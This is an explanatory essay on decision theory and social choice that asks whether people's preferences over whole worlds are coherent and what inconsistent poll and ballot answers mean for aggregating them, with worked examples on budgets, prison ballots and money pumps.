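# Whether human preferences over whole worlds are coherent, and what contradictory polls and votes mean for aggregating them

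## Preferences, worlds and coherence: the ideas needed

Polls, elections and referendums collect people's opinions on political questions, usually one question at a time. Social choice theory studies how a group can combine its members' opinions into a single result. Much of the theory assumes that each person ranks the possible outcomes consistently, but the answers people give in polls and votes are often inconsistent. People may lack consistent preferences about how the world as a whole should be, or polls and votes may be poor ways to find those preferences out. The difference matters to anyone who has to act on what a public wants, including governments and, more recently, companies that train AI systems on human judgments.

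### Three wishes and one budget

Suppose a person tells a pollster they want lower taxes, more public services and a balanced budget. The government raises 100 billion a year in taxes and spends all of it on services. Lower taxes reduce revenue to, say, 95 billion, and more services raise spending to 105 billion, which leaves the government 10 billion short. It could borrow the money, but then the budget wouldn't balance. Faster growth might bring in the missing money at the lower tax rates, so the example holds growth fixed, along with the amount of service each billion buys. Under these assumptions, the government can satisfy any two of the wishes but not all three.

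| Package | Taxes | Services | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small State | lower | fewer | balanced |
| Large State | higher | more | balanced |
| Deficit | lower | more | in deficit |

A package is one combination of outcomes on several issues. Three yes-or-no issues make eight packages, and this government can carry out seven of them. The person has said yes to each outcome in the eighth, which the government cannot carry out.

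The contradiction may come from the person's preferences, from the questions, or from the way the answers are added up. The person may have no settled view about which of the available packages is best. The pollster's questions did not mention what each item would require giving up, so someone with a firm view about packages could still say yes to each item taken alone. And if a newspaper reports that "the public" wants all three things, the contradiction may come only from combining the answers, because the three majorities may consist of different people.

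### Preferences over worlds

Philosophers use the word "preference" more narrowly than pollsters do. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a preference is a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a particular person ranks X against Y. "I would rather have Small State than Large State" has that form, but "I want lower taxes" does not, because it names only one item. A person's preference relation is the set of all such comparisons she makes over a given set of options. It is usually defined using the comparison "at least as good as". A person strictly prefers X to Y if she finds X at least as good as Y but not the other way round, and she is indifferent if she finds each at least as good as the other.

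Economists who hold the "revealed preference" view identify preferences with choices, or with dispositions to choose. Most philosophers and decision theorists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), take a preference to be a judgment that explains a person's choices. If the mark on a ballot is the preference, there is little room to ask whether the ballot recorded it wrongly. But if the preference is a judgment, a vote or poll answer is only evidence of it and can be misleading. *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences in machine learning, lists some ways this happens: people act from habit, get tired, respond to context, and sometimes choose strategically.

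The options that matter most for this question are possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could be, with every issue settled. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Metaphysics* gives a formal version that goes back to the logician Saul Kripke. In this version, a world corresponds to a consistent set of statements that contains, for every statement, either that statement or its negation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* describes a world more intuitively, as a single situation that includes everything.

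Large State settles only three issues. It leaves open which taxes rise, which services expand and everything else, so it is not a single world but a description that fits a vast number of them. A preference over worlds is a ranking of whole worlds, possibly with gaps. No world with the fixed rate of growth fulfils all three of the person's wishes, so nobody who ranks those worlds has to rank that combination.

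### What coherence requires

Coherence means satisfying stated consistency conditions, and authors differ on how many conditions they include. The central one is transitivity, which requires that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. For example, if she prefers Large State to Deficit and Deficit to Small State, transitivity requires her to prefer Large State to Small State. If she prefers Small State to Large State, her preferences form a cycle, and whichever of the three packages she considers, she prefers another.

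Completeness is the condition that for any two options, a person either prefers one or finds them exactly equally good. Someone with no view about two options fails this condition, because having no view is different from judging them equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on preferences distinguishes several kinds of gap. Sometimes a person has not thought about a comparison, and reflection would fill the gap in just one way. Sometimes reflection could fill it in any of several ways, and which one is not yet settled. Sometimes nothing will fill it. For example, a person may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be better or worse than the extinction of the giant panda. A pollster who insists on an answer will get one in all of these cases, and the recorded answers will not show which kind of gap was behind them.

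Many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness. They hold that rationality governs the judgments a person has but does not require a judgment on everything. A common compromise, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Richard Jeffrey, requires only that a person could fill in the missing comparisons without violating the other conditions, transitivity in particular.

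### Utility and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

If a person's ranking of finitely many options is both complete and transitive, she can line the options up from worst to best and number them. An assignment of numbers that matches the ranking is a utility function. Say she puts Large State first, Deficit second and Small State third. Then 10, 5 and 0 will do, and so will 8, 4 and 2, since only the order counts. The numbers do not measure pleasure, and they add nothing to the ranking. (With infinitely many options, and there may be infinitely many worlds, even a complete and transitive ranking can lack a utility function. The economist Gérard Debreu's 1954 counterexample is a lexicographic ranking, in which the smallest gain in one good outweighs any amount of another.)

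A ranking of outcomes is not always enough to choose between options when the outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the same person can have Deficit for certain, or a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of Large State and a 60 per cent chance of Small State. The expected utility of the gamble is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If Large State has a utility of 10, Deficit 5 and Small State 0, the gamble has an expected utility of 4, compared with 5 for Deficit. If the utilities are 8, 4 and 2 instead, the gamble has an expected utility of 4.4, compared with 4 for Deficit. Both sets of utilities fit her ranking, but she should choose Deficit under the first and the gamble under the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the same figures for a walker who is deciding whether to take an umbrella.

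The philosopher Frank Ramsey, and later the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, used a person's preferences over gambles to fix the distances as well as the order. We assign Large State a utility of 1 and Small State a utility of 0, then vary the chances in a gamble between them until she is indifferent between the gamble and a certainty of Deficit. If that happens when Large State has a probability of 3/4, Deficit has a utility of 3/4.

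In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern published the conditions under which this method works. Her preferences over gambles must be complete and transitive, and they must satisfy two further axioms:

- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she finds B at least as good as A, she still does after someone mixes the same chance of the same third outcome into both.

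A person's preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if her ranking of gambles matches their order of expected utility under some utility function. That function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, which is also how the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales differ.

So coherent preferences over gambles are preferences that an observer can represent as maximising expected utility. This result is conditional, so it does not show that anybody has such preferences, and there is good evidence that many people do not. The best-known case comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a person draws one ticket from a hundred. People first choose between a certain $2,400 and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 tickets and nothing on the last one. Many take the certain $2,400. Then the 66 tickets become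 worthless under both options, so people choose between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33. Many now choose the $2,500. But in each choice the 66 tickets pay the same under both options, so independence requires a person to choose the same way both times. Many people see nothing irrational in the switch, and theorists still disagree about whether the people or the axiom is mistaken.

Such failures also occur outside odd lotteries. Edward Elliott, who works on such theorems, points out that ordinary people are little like the highly idealised agents the theorems describe, who have infinitely precise degrees of belief and know every truth that can be reached by reasoning alone.

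The theorem has two further limits, even for someone who satisfies every axiom. First, an observer can represent her as maximising expected utility, but critics of the theorem's wider use argue that this does not show she really has those utilities, because other representations fit the same preferences. Second, the utilities cannot be compared between people. Two voters might rank the three packages identically and agree about every gamble among them, even though one loves Large State and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives. The theorem assigns both the same utility function, so adding up how strongly different people feel requires other information.

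### Majority rule and the Borda score

An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many people's preferences or judgments into one collective result. In *Social Choice Theory*, the philosopher Christian List treats it as a function that assigns a decision to each admissible combination of votes. Even a small group has many possible rules, so choosing one takes some argument. Three people voting yes or no on one question can produce eight combinations of votes, and if each can lead to a yes, a no or a tie, there are 3 to the power of 8, or 6,561, possible rules.

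With two options, majority rule picks the one that more voters prefer. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that it is the only rule that accepts every possible combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds positively when voters change sides, so that a switch towards an option never hurts it and always breaks a tie in its favour. However, majority rule ignores how much each voter has at stake. List reports a result by Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey that when stakes differ, weighting each vote by the voter's stake produces more total utility than weighting all votes equally. Using that result requires comparing stakes across people, which cannot be done with the von Neumann–Morgenstern numbers.

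With three or more options, one can apply majority rule to each pair in turn. The Borda score instead uses each voter's whole ranking. With three options, each voter gives two points to her favourite, one to her second choice and none to her last. *Aggregation* shows that an option's total score equals the number of times a voter ranks it above another option, counted across all voters.

In an example with five voters, three dislike debt above all and rank Small State first, Large State second and Deficit last. The other two care most about services and rank Large State first, Deficit second and Small State last.

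| Package | Voters who prefer it to each rival | Borda score |
|---|---|---|
| Small State | 3 over Large State, 3 over Deficit | 6 |
| Large State | 2 over Small State, 5 over Deficit | 7 |
| Deficit | 2 over Small State, 0 over Large State | 2 |

Small State beats each rival by three votes to two, so it wins under majority rule. Large State has the highest Borda score. All five voters are perfectly consistent and their rankings are fully known, and there is still no agreed answer to what the group wants. It depends on whether a narrow majority's first choice should count for more than an option that nobody puts last. (Pairwise majorities can also do something worse and run in a circle, even though every voter's own ranking is transitive.)

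The Borda score has its own weakness, because voters can gain by misreporting their rankings. Suppose the two service-minded voters truly rank Small State second and Deficit last. If they report this, Small State wins with 8 against 7 for Large State. If they instead put Small State last, its score falls to 6 and Large State, their favourite, wins. Nobody has changed their preference between Small State and Large State. Only the reported position of Deficit has changed, and Deficit was never going to win. List notes that nearly all familiar ranked voting methods for three or more options are similarly sensitive to how voters rank other options, which makes them vulnerable to strategic voting. So even a complete ranking on a ballot may not be the voter's true ranking.

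### Three conflicts that sound alike

People who call the public contradictory often mix up separate claims. One is that a single person's answers conflict, as when the same respondent says yes to lower taxes, more services and a balanced budget. A researcher can't establish this from published percentages alone and needs the individual records. Conflicting answers still don't establish that the person's preferences over packages of policies conflict, because nobody asked her to choose among packages.

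Another claim is that a majority's answers conflict, because more than half of respondents say yes to each wish. This can happen even when every respondent is consistent. Suppose three voters each favour a different one of the three packages in the first table, and say yes only to the two wishes their package grants. Every wish then wins by two to one. More generally, if a share *s* of respondents says yes to each of three questions, the share that says yes to all three could be as low as 3*s* − 2, or zero where that figure is negative. If each majority is 60 per cent, it is possible that nobody said yes to all three questions, but if each is 80 per cent, at least 40 per cent of respondents must have done so.

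The remaining claim is that a poll and a vote on the same matter conflict. For example, most poll respondents favour a measure, and most voters then reject it. The poll and the vote may differ in who took part, the wording, the date and what people knew about the measure's cost. To show that individuals contradicted themselves, a researcher would have to follow the same people from the poll to the ballot. Even then, some of those who switched may have changed their minds.

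## Wanting a policy and preferring a whole world

We can learn very little about how a person ranks whole worlds from her opinion on one issue, such as taxes.

Even an opinion that compares two items can be unclear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who prefers having a dog to having a cat. She may mean that she would rather have only a dog than only a cat. If she already has a cat, she may mean that she would like a dog as well. If she already has a dog, she may mean that she would rather not add a cat. Each reading compares a different pair of combinations. Someone who wants exactly one pet, ideally a dog, would agree with the first reading but not the second.

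Most poll questions name only one item, so we have to supply the alternative. The natural choice is the item's absence, so a person wants longer prison sentences if she prefers having them to not having them. She can want them in this sense without thinking they are good. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright considered defining a good state of affairs as one that is preferable to its contradictory, but concluded in *The logic of preference reconsidered* (1972) that this definition conflicts with several deep-rooted intuitions. For example, a person may prefer a tax rise to no tax rise because the state is nearly bankrupt, and still think tax rises are bad. For a vote, though, what matters is the comparison with the policy's absence.

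### Packages and separable preferences

With *n* yes-or-no issues, there are 2 to the power *n* possible packages, so two issues make four packages and ten make 1,024. California's 1990 ballot carried 28 statewide propositions, enough for about 268 million packages, but each voter gave at most 28 answers.

A preference on one issue is separable if it stays the same however the other issues turn out. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker, in *How Should Voting on Related Propositions Be Conducted?*, call a voter's preferences "independent" when this holds for every issue, and keep "separable" for a stricter condition that differs from independence only when there are three or more issues. A voter with independent preferences can answer each question without knowing anything about the others, and she won't regret any of her answers once the results are in.

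Few of the possible rankings have this property. With two issues, a voter can rank the four packages in 24 ways, leaving out ties. There are four possibilities for which outcome she favours on each issue. In a separable ranking, the package with both favoured outcomes comes first and the package with neither comes last. The other two can go in either order, so 4 × 2 = 8 of the 24 rankings are separable. With three issues, only 384 of the 40,320 possible rankings of the eight packages are separable, just under 1 per cent. With four or more issues, the share is negligible.

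These are counts of logically possible rankings. We could infer from them how common separable preferences are only if every ranking were equally likely, and Brams and colleagues say this was surely not the case for the Los Angeles voters they studied. A voter who simply wants as many environmental measures as possible has separable preferences on all of them, and there may be many voters like her. We need evidence from real respondents to know how many people's preferences on one issue depend on another.

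### Longer sentences and new prisons

Brams and colleagues describe a voter who faces two propositions, one to lengthen prison sentences for certain crimes and one to build new prisons. She supports both, but because she thinks the prisons are already overcrowded, she would rather have neither than only one. Her third choice is new prisons alone, and her last is longer sentences alone, which would leave nowhere to put the prisoners. The utilities in the table are made up to fit her ranking.

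| Package | Longer sentences | New prisons | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both (YY) | yes | yes | 10 |
| Neither (NN) | no | no | 6 |
| Prisons Only (NY) | no | yes | 4 |
| Sentences Only (YN) | yes | no | 0 |

Does she want longer sentences? If the state builds new prisons, longer sentences take her from 4 to 10. If it doesn't, they take her from 6 to 0. Let *q* be the probability that the state builds new prisons, and assume for now that the result on sentences makes no difference to it. Then the expected utilities are:

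- Longer sentences: 10*q* + 0(1 − *q*) = 10*q*
- No change in sentences: 4*q* + 6(1 − *q*) = 6 − 2*q*

Longer sentences have the higher expected utility for her when 10*q* is greater than 6 − 2*q*, which is when *q* is above one half. If she puts the chance of new prisons at 70 per cent, longer sentences have an expected utility of 7, compared with 4.6 for no change. At 30 per cent the figures are 3 and 5.4. So if her estimate fell from 70 to 30 per cent between March and October, she could truthfully tell a pollster yes in March and no in October without changing her mind about any package.

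The threshold is one half because she stands to gain 6 from longer sentences if there are new prisons and to lose 6 if there aren't. Another voter might rank the packages the same way but have utilities of 10, 9, 8 and 0. He would gain only 2 from longer sentences if there are new prisons and lose 9 if there aren't, so he wants them only if the chance of new prisons is above 9/11, or about 82 per cent. If both voters put that chance at 70 per cent, she wants longer sentences and he doesn't, even though they rank all four packages in the same order.

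Her answers can also mislead when we combine them. By the same method, she wants new prisons whenever the chance of longer sentences is above one sixth. If she thinks each proposition has a one-in-three chance of passing, she does best to say no to longer sentences and yes to new prisons. Anyone who combined those two answers would conclude that Prisons Only was her favourite, but she ranks it third out of four.

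In the prisons example, passing one measure makes the other more attractive, but it can also work the other way. Brams and colleagues describe a voter who likes two bond issues about equally but worries that passing both would damage the state's credit rating or push up interest rates. If either passes, she wants the other to fail. If the state announced the first result before holding the second vote, she could respond to it, but on a single ballot she has to guess whether the other measure will pass.

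### Averaging over worlds

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in a theory he published in 1965, gave a general form to this kind of calculation. His theory is about propositions, which are things that can be true or false. We can think of a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true, so "sentences get longer" is the set of all worlds in which they do. To find how desirable a proposition *p* is, we divide it into separate ways it could be true, *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, which between them cover every case. Then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out:

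Des(*p*) = Des(*p*₁) × P(*p*₁ | *p*) + … + Des(*p*ₙ) × P(*p*ₙ | *p*)

Here P(*p*₁ | *p*) is the probability of *p*₁ given *p*. So the desirability of a proposition is the average utility of the worlds where it holds, weighted by their probability given the proposition. We could work with four packages because the separate ways *p* can be true don't have to be single worlds. Each can have a desirability that is itself an average over finer cases.

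The probabilities are conditional on the proposition, and this can change the answer. Suppose the voter thinks the state would probably respond to longer sentences by building prisons, so she puts the chance of new prisons at 80 per cent if sentences get longer and 20 per cent if they don't. Longer sentences now have a desirability of 8, against 5.6 for no change, so she wants them. If she gives longer sentences a 30 per cent chance of passing, the overall chance of new prisons is only 38 per cent. That is below one half, but the threshold of one half applied only when the two results were unconnected.

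One axiom of Jeffrey's theory is that no proposition is better than all the ways it could be true, or worse than all of them. For our voter, the desirability of longer sentences therefore lies between 0 and 10, and that of no change between 4 and 6. These ranges overlap, so her ranking of packages doesn't determine which policy she prefers. That depends on her beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) has a simpler example, in which a person wants to eat sushi, learns that the fish is old, and no longer wants it. Presumably he preferred fresh sushi to none, and none to bad sushi, all along.

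Jeffrey's average can also explain the person who wanted lower taxes, more services and a balanced budget. Suppose the utility of a package to her is the number of these wishes it grants, and she thinks the seven packages the government can carry out are equally likely. The three with lower taxes grant two, two and one of her wishes, an average of 5/3. The four with higher taxes grant two, one, one and none, an average of 1. So she wants lower taxes, and by the same arithmetic she wants more services and a balanced budget. Her preferences are coherent, and she may know that she can't have all three.

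Her answers depend partly on packages that are bad in every respect, such as higher taxes and fewer services with a deficit. Suppose she learns that only Small State, Large State and Deficit are on offer. Large State is the only one with higher taxes, so if she wants lower taxes, she must rate it below the average of the other two, and therefore below the average of all three. Likewise, wanting more services puts Small State below the overall average, and wanting a balanced budget puts Deficit below it. Three packages can't all be below their own average, so nobody who sees the choice this way, and whose opinions fit Jeffrey's formula, can want all three things. Whether the three answers are contradictory depends on which packages she thinks might happen, and pollsters rarely ask about that.

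It's also hard to work backwards from people's opinions to their preferences over worlds. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that a person's preferences over propositions fit Jeffrey's formula if they meet certain conditions. But the same preferences usually fit more than one combination of beliefs and desires, and these combinations can differ on which of two propositions is more likely. So an observer who knew all of a person's opinions about policy might still be unable to separate what she wants from what she expects.

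### Other things being equal

A different approach tries to leave beliefs out. When people say they favour a policy, they often mean that they favour it other things being equal, or *ceteris paribus*. In 1963 von Wright built this idea into one of the first complete logics of preference. On his principle, a person who prefers one thing to another must do so whether any unrelated matter is true in both cases or false in both. *Everything else being equal* (van Benthem, Roy and Girard, 2007) gives the example of asking whether someone would rather lose her umbrella or her raincoat. We should assume that she keeps her boots in both cases or loses them in both.

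Hansson (2001), in *Pairwise Combinative Preferences*, recalls telling his wife that a round table would be better for their living room than a square one. He meant that a round table would be better than a square one of much the same height, wood, finish and price, not that any round table would be better than any square one.

Hansson had already worked out a general method in *What is ceteris paribus preference?* (1996). It starts from a ranking of complete alternatives and a rule that picks out which pairs make a fair comparison. Round is at least as good as square if the round table is at least as good in every pair the rule picks out. The alternatives only have to be complete for the context, rather than whole worlds, so for a table they include the price but not who wins the next election.

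On a ballot, the fair pairs are packages that differ on one issue and agree on all the others. A voter's preferences are separable exactly when, on each issue, she prefers the same side in every fair pair. The voter in the prisons example doesn't meet this condition on either issue. She prefers Both to Prisons Only, so she wants longer sentences if new prisons are built, but she also prefers Neither to Sentences Only, so she doesn't want them otherwise. If a pollster asks her whether she favours longer sentences, other things being equal, she has no right answer to give, even though her ranking of the packages is complete and transitive.

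One way round this is to record the conditions along with the preference. Computer scientists do this with conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, which contain a small table for each issue. Hers would have the entries "if new prisons, longer sentences" and "if no new prisons, no longer sentences", and a similar pair for prisons. When there are many issues, this is much shorter than a ranking of every package. But each entry only compares packages that differ on a single issue. We can work out from her entries that she prefers Both and Neither to either Prisons Only or Sentences Only, but not that she prefers Both to Neither.

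We could also read the phrase as "other things being normal", which van Benthem and colleagues distinguish from "other things being equal". A man may prefer red wine to white, but not when the red is poisoned and the white isn't. Keeping other things equal means comparing only glasses that are both poisoned or both safe, while keeping them normal means assuming that nobody has poisoned the wine. The normal reading might give our voter an answer, because we could decide that states normally build prisons when they lengthen sentences. But that again relies on a belief about what is likely, which the approach was meant to avoid.

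### When a policy would be bad news

Jeffrey's account has trouble with a different kind of voter. Suppose she favours longer prison sentences whether crime is rising or falling. If crime is falling, her utility is 10 with longer sentences and 8 without. If it's rising, her utility is 4 with longer sentences and 2 without. She believes the ballot measure is much more likely to pass if crime is rising, because the public will be alarmed. If it passes, she'll think there is an 80 per cent chance that crime is rising, and if it fails, a 30 per cent chance.

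Other things being equal, she wants longer sentences. But on Jeffrey's formula, longer sentences have a desirability of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2, compared with 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2 for no change. The formula measures how welcome the news would be, and news that the proposition had passed would be unwelcome because of what it suggested about crime. This seems a poor reason to oppose longer sentences, since they didn't cause the crime.

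The usual fix comes from causal decision theory. We ask how likely the policy would be to bring about each world, rather than how likely each world is given that the policy passes. Passing the proposition can't change whether crime was already rising, so the chance of rising crime is the same either way, and longer sentences score 2 higher. In the prisons example, the voter's answer still depends, as it should, on whether the prisons would be there.

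### Small worlds and the grand world

All of these calculations used packages, which leave most issues open. The American statistician Leonard Savage faced this problem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In his theory, a person chooses between acts, and the outcome of each act depends on facts she can't control. Each outcome has to include everything that matters to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone deciding whether to buy lemonade or cocoa for the weekend. "I drink lemonade" is too vague to be an outcome, because lemonade is better on a hot day. Even "I drink lemonade in hot weather" may be too vague, because it may also matter whether she shares it with a friend who loves lemonade. If we kept adding such details, each outcome would end up as a complete world.

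In practice everyone uses a simplified description of the world. Savage called such a description a small world, in contrast to the grand world, which leaves nothing out. According to *Making decisions in large worlds*, he explained that in a small world you can always look before you leap, but in a large one you have to cross some bridges when you come to them. The economist Binmore (2017) notes in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage thought it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside a small world.

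Describing the options in more detail can reverse a voter's ranking of them. Suppose the state could pay for new prisons by raising taxes or by cutting school budgets, and the voter in the prisons example much prefers higher taxes to school cuts. The last two columns of the table give the average utility of each package at two probabilities of school cuts.

| Package | Utility if taxes pay | Utility if schools pay | Average, 20% chance of cuts | Average, 80% chance of cuts |
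|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 12 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| Neither | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Prisons Only | 6 | −4 | 4 | −2 |
| Sentences Only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a 20 per cent chance of cuts, we get the utilities we started with. With an 80 per cent chance, Neither moves ahead of Both, and Prisons Only drops to last place. She now wants new prisons only if the chance of longer sentences is above two thirds, up from one sixth.

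If she had already thought about school budgets and put the chance of cuts at 20 per cent, her original ranking correctly summarized a finer one. When she learns that cuts are likely, only her beliefs change, as with the old fish. But she may never have thought about how the state would pay. Then her 10 for Both was not an average over more detailed outcomes, and we can't assume that a finer ranking lay behind it. She would give a pollster the same answers in either case.

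Adding detail to outcomes also causes trouble for Savage's theory. To prove his main result, he needed people to have preferences over every possible way of matching outcomes to facts, which he called acts. Once the outcomes mention the weather, one of these acts gives a person lemonade in hot weather on a day when it's cold. Nobody could perform this act, and it's hard to see why a rational person should have a preference about it. But without such acts, Savage's axioms are not enough to prove his result. Jeffrey's theory avoids the problem because it only requires preferences over propositions that the person thinks are possible. It still requires her to rank an enormous number of them, since she can divide every proposition into finer ones.

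The statistician Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, argued that people construct their small worlds, along with their probabilities and preferences. He saw an expected-utility analysis as an argument that compares a real decision to a gambler's choice in a game of chance, and he thought other arguments were sometimes better. If he is right, the voter who had never thought about school budgets may have had no preference between the finer versions of Both and Neither until someone described them to her.

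## Whether preferences over whole worlds must be coherent, or could fail to be

The voters in the earlier examples ranked packages transitively, and the difficulty was inferring those rankings from their answers. But some people's preferences may be circular, or have gaps that no amount of thought would fill. Philosophers disagree about whether such people are making a mistake.

### The money pump

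The best-known argument against circular preferences is that someone could exploit them. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) defends it most fully. One of the book's examples is a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When she can't taste a difference, she prefers less sugar, so she prefers one lump to two and two to three. But she can tell one lump from three, and she has a sweet tooth, so she prefers three to one. These preferences form a cycle, though each seems sensible on its own.

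Suppose she has a one-lump cup. A trader offers her a three-lump cup for it, and she accepts. He then offers her a two-lump cup for the three-lump cup, and she accepts again. Finally, he offers her the one-lump cup back for the two-lump cup and ten cents. She prefers one lump to two, so she pays, and ends up with her original cup and ten cents less.

This version works only on someone who doesn't look ahead. If she knows about all three offers, she can predict that she would accept the last one, so accepting the second would leave her with one lump and ten cents poorer. She likes that less than having three lumps, so she accepts the first offer, refuses the second, and ends up with three lumps without paying anything.

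Gustafsson answers by putting the payment first. The trader offers to go away for ten cents. If she refuses, he offers two lumps for her one, and if she refuses that too, he offers three lumps for her one. She knows all this from the start and works backwards from the last row of the table.

| Offer | If she accepts | What she expects if she refuses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one lump, ten cents poorer | two lumps | accept |
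| 2 | two lumps | three lumps | accept |
| 3 | three lumps | one lump | accept |

Here her foresight leads her to pay ten cents to keep her one-lump cup, although she could have kept it for free by refusing every offer.

The argument needs more than the cycle. Its other premises are:

- Willingness to pay: if she prefers one thing to another, there is some price, perhaps a tiny one, that she would pay for it.
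- Foresight: she predicts her own later choices and takes them into account.
- Separability: at each step, only the options still ahead of her bear on what it is rational to choose. (This has nothing to do with separable preferences.)
- Unexploitability: it is irrational to pay knowingly for something she could have kept for free.
- Possibility: somebody could face this series of offers.
- No luck: if certain preferences would force a person to act irrationally in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation.

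### Testing the premises

Gustafsson defends the first premise by arguing that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another must prefer it by some margin. A lexicographic ranking, like the one in Debreu's counterexample, has no such margin. Someone who puts money first, and uses sugar only to break ties, prefers one lump to two but wouldn't give up a cent for it. But she might accept a longer wait or a cooler cup for it, if she cares about those things, so she is a counterexample to the premise only if everything else she cares about also takes absolute priority over sugar. Likewise, a voter might refuse on principle to pay for a policy but still be willing to queue for an hour to vote for it.

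Relying on foresight can also look suspicious, because reasoning backwards sometimes requires a person to trust that she would choose sensibly at a point she could only have reached by mistake. Putting the payment first largely avoids this problem, because backward reasoning leads her to accept the first offer, and then the offers stop. Gustafsson shows that she only needs to trust herself to choose sensibly for as long as she has made no mistake.

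Many critics attack separability. They argue that the coffee drinker could decide at the start to refuse all three offers, and then do so. *money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a post on a web forum, similarly objects that a person who knows someone is trying to pump her can refuse trades she would otherwise like, and end up better off. Gustafsson replies that at the third offer, following the plan means drinking coffee with one lump when she prefers three and can have them. If her preferences already cover everything she cares about, she has no reason to refuse. If she changes her preferences to make the plan attractive, she escapes the pump by giving up the cycle, which suggests there was something wrong with the cycle.

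This is a good reply against cyclic preferences, because the plan makes her act against a preference she still has. It is much weaker against people with gaps in their preferences.

Because of the last premise, it doesn't matter that such traders are rare. Gustafsson thinks whether a person is rational shouldn't depend on the situations she happens to meet, so he doesn't need to show that cycles are likely to cost anyone money. Someone who thinks coherence is only worth having when it brings some benefit will find the argument unimpressive. She could also ask why the coffee drinker should give up a preference about sugar rather than her preference for keeping ten cents. The argument only shows that the coffee drinker must give up at least one of her preferences, though in practice few people would choose to stop caring about money.

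Even if every premise holds, the classic argument doesn't establish transitivity. Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that it covers only cycles of strict preference. Suppose another drinker cares only about taste. She is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but prefers three to one. Her preferences violate transitivity without forming a cycle of strict preferences, and she has no reason to accept the first offer in the table. If she refuses, she will end up with two or three lumps. She likes either at least as much as one lump, which would cost her ten cents. Gustafsson has further money pumps for such cases, but his argument for full transitivity assumes that preferences are complete.

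### Gaps and small improvements

Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) gives the example of someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. She doesn't prefer either. If she were indifferent between them, she would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album, since she prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone. But she may well still have no preference after the dollar is added. In that case she has a gap in her preferences between the egg and the album, meaning that she neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

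A sceptic could say that she does rank the two but doesn't know which way. A dollar wouldn't resolve that doubt either. So the test shows that she isn't knowingly indifferent, but it can't rule out a hidden ranking.

A voter's preferences can be complete even if she has never compared some pairs of worlds. Gustafsson treats a preference as a disposition to rank two things if one were to compare them, and likens it to a calculator, which doesn't store every sum but can work out any sum on request. On this account, her preferences have a gap only if there are two worlds she still wouldn't rank after comparing them.

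People with gaps in their preferences can also lose money. Suppose she owns the egg and swaps it for the album, which she may do because she doesn't prefer the egg. Then she pays a dollar to swap back, which she may do because losing a dollar doesn't make her prefer the album. She now has the egg again but is a dollar poorer. An observer who took each swap to show a preference, and knew she'd rather have the dollar, would record a cycle, although her preferences aren't cyclic. This complicates laboratory tests of transitivity.

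But unlike the coffee drinker, she didn't have to make either swap. Thornley says she can avoid the loss with a policy of never choosing an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg, she won't accept the egg minus a dollar, so she keeps the album.

Could this policy ever make her act against her preferences? Thornley argues that it couldn't, if she knows what offers are coming, looks ahead, and has transitive strict preferences. The proof goes like this:

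1. Suppose the policy rules out an option P, because she likes P less than some X that she turned down earlier. That leaves her with Q.
2. The policy would make her act against her preferences only if she liked Q less than P.
3. By transitivity, she would then like Q less than X as well.
4. So everything she could have reached by turning down X was worse than X. Looking ahead, she would have seen this and taken X.

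So the situation in step 2 never arises. The policy also does better than a more cautious one John Wentworth suggested, which was to trade only for things she strictly prefers. Under that policy, she would refuse to swap the egg for the album, even if she could then swap the album for the egg plus a dollar.

### Whether the policy is a good answer

Gustafsson's money pump is meant to force a loss on someone with gaps in her preferences. She owns the egg, and the trader makes her four offers in turn, stopping as soon as she accepts one. She can pay one dollar to make him leave, pay two dollars to make him leave, swap the egg for the album, or swap the egg for the album and pay a dollar. If she refuses them all, she keeps the egg.

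At the fourth offer she might choose either option, because of the gap. So she should take the album at the third offer, since refusing risks paying a dollar for an album she could have had for nothing, with no chance of getting anything she prefers to the album. At the second offer she is therefore choosing between the album and the egg minus two dollars, and again she might choose either. So she pays the dollar at the first offer, since refusing risks paying two dollars instead of one, with no chance of getting anything she prefers to the egg minus one dollar.

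Under Thornley's policy, this reasoning fails at the fourth offer. She has already turned down the album when it was free, so she won't pay a dollar for it. She can refuse every offer and keep the egg.

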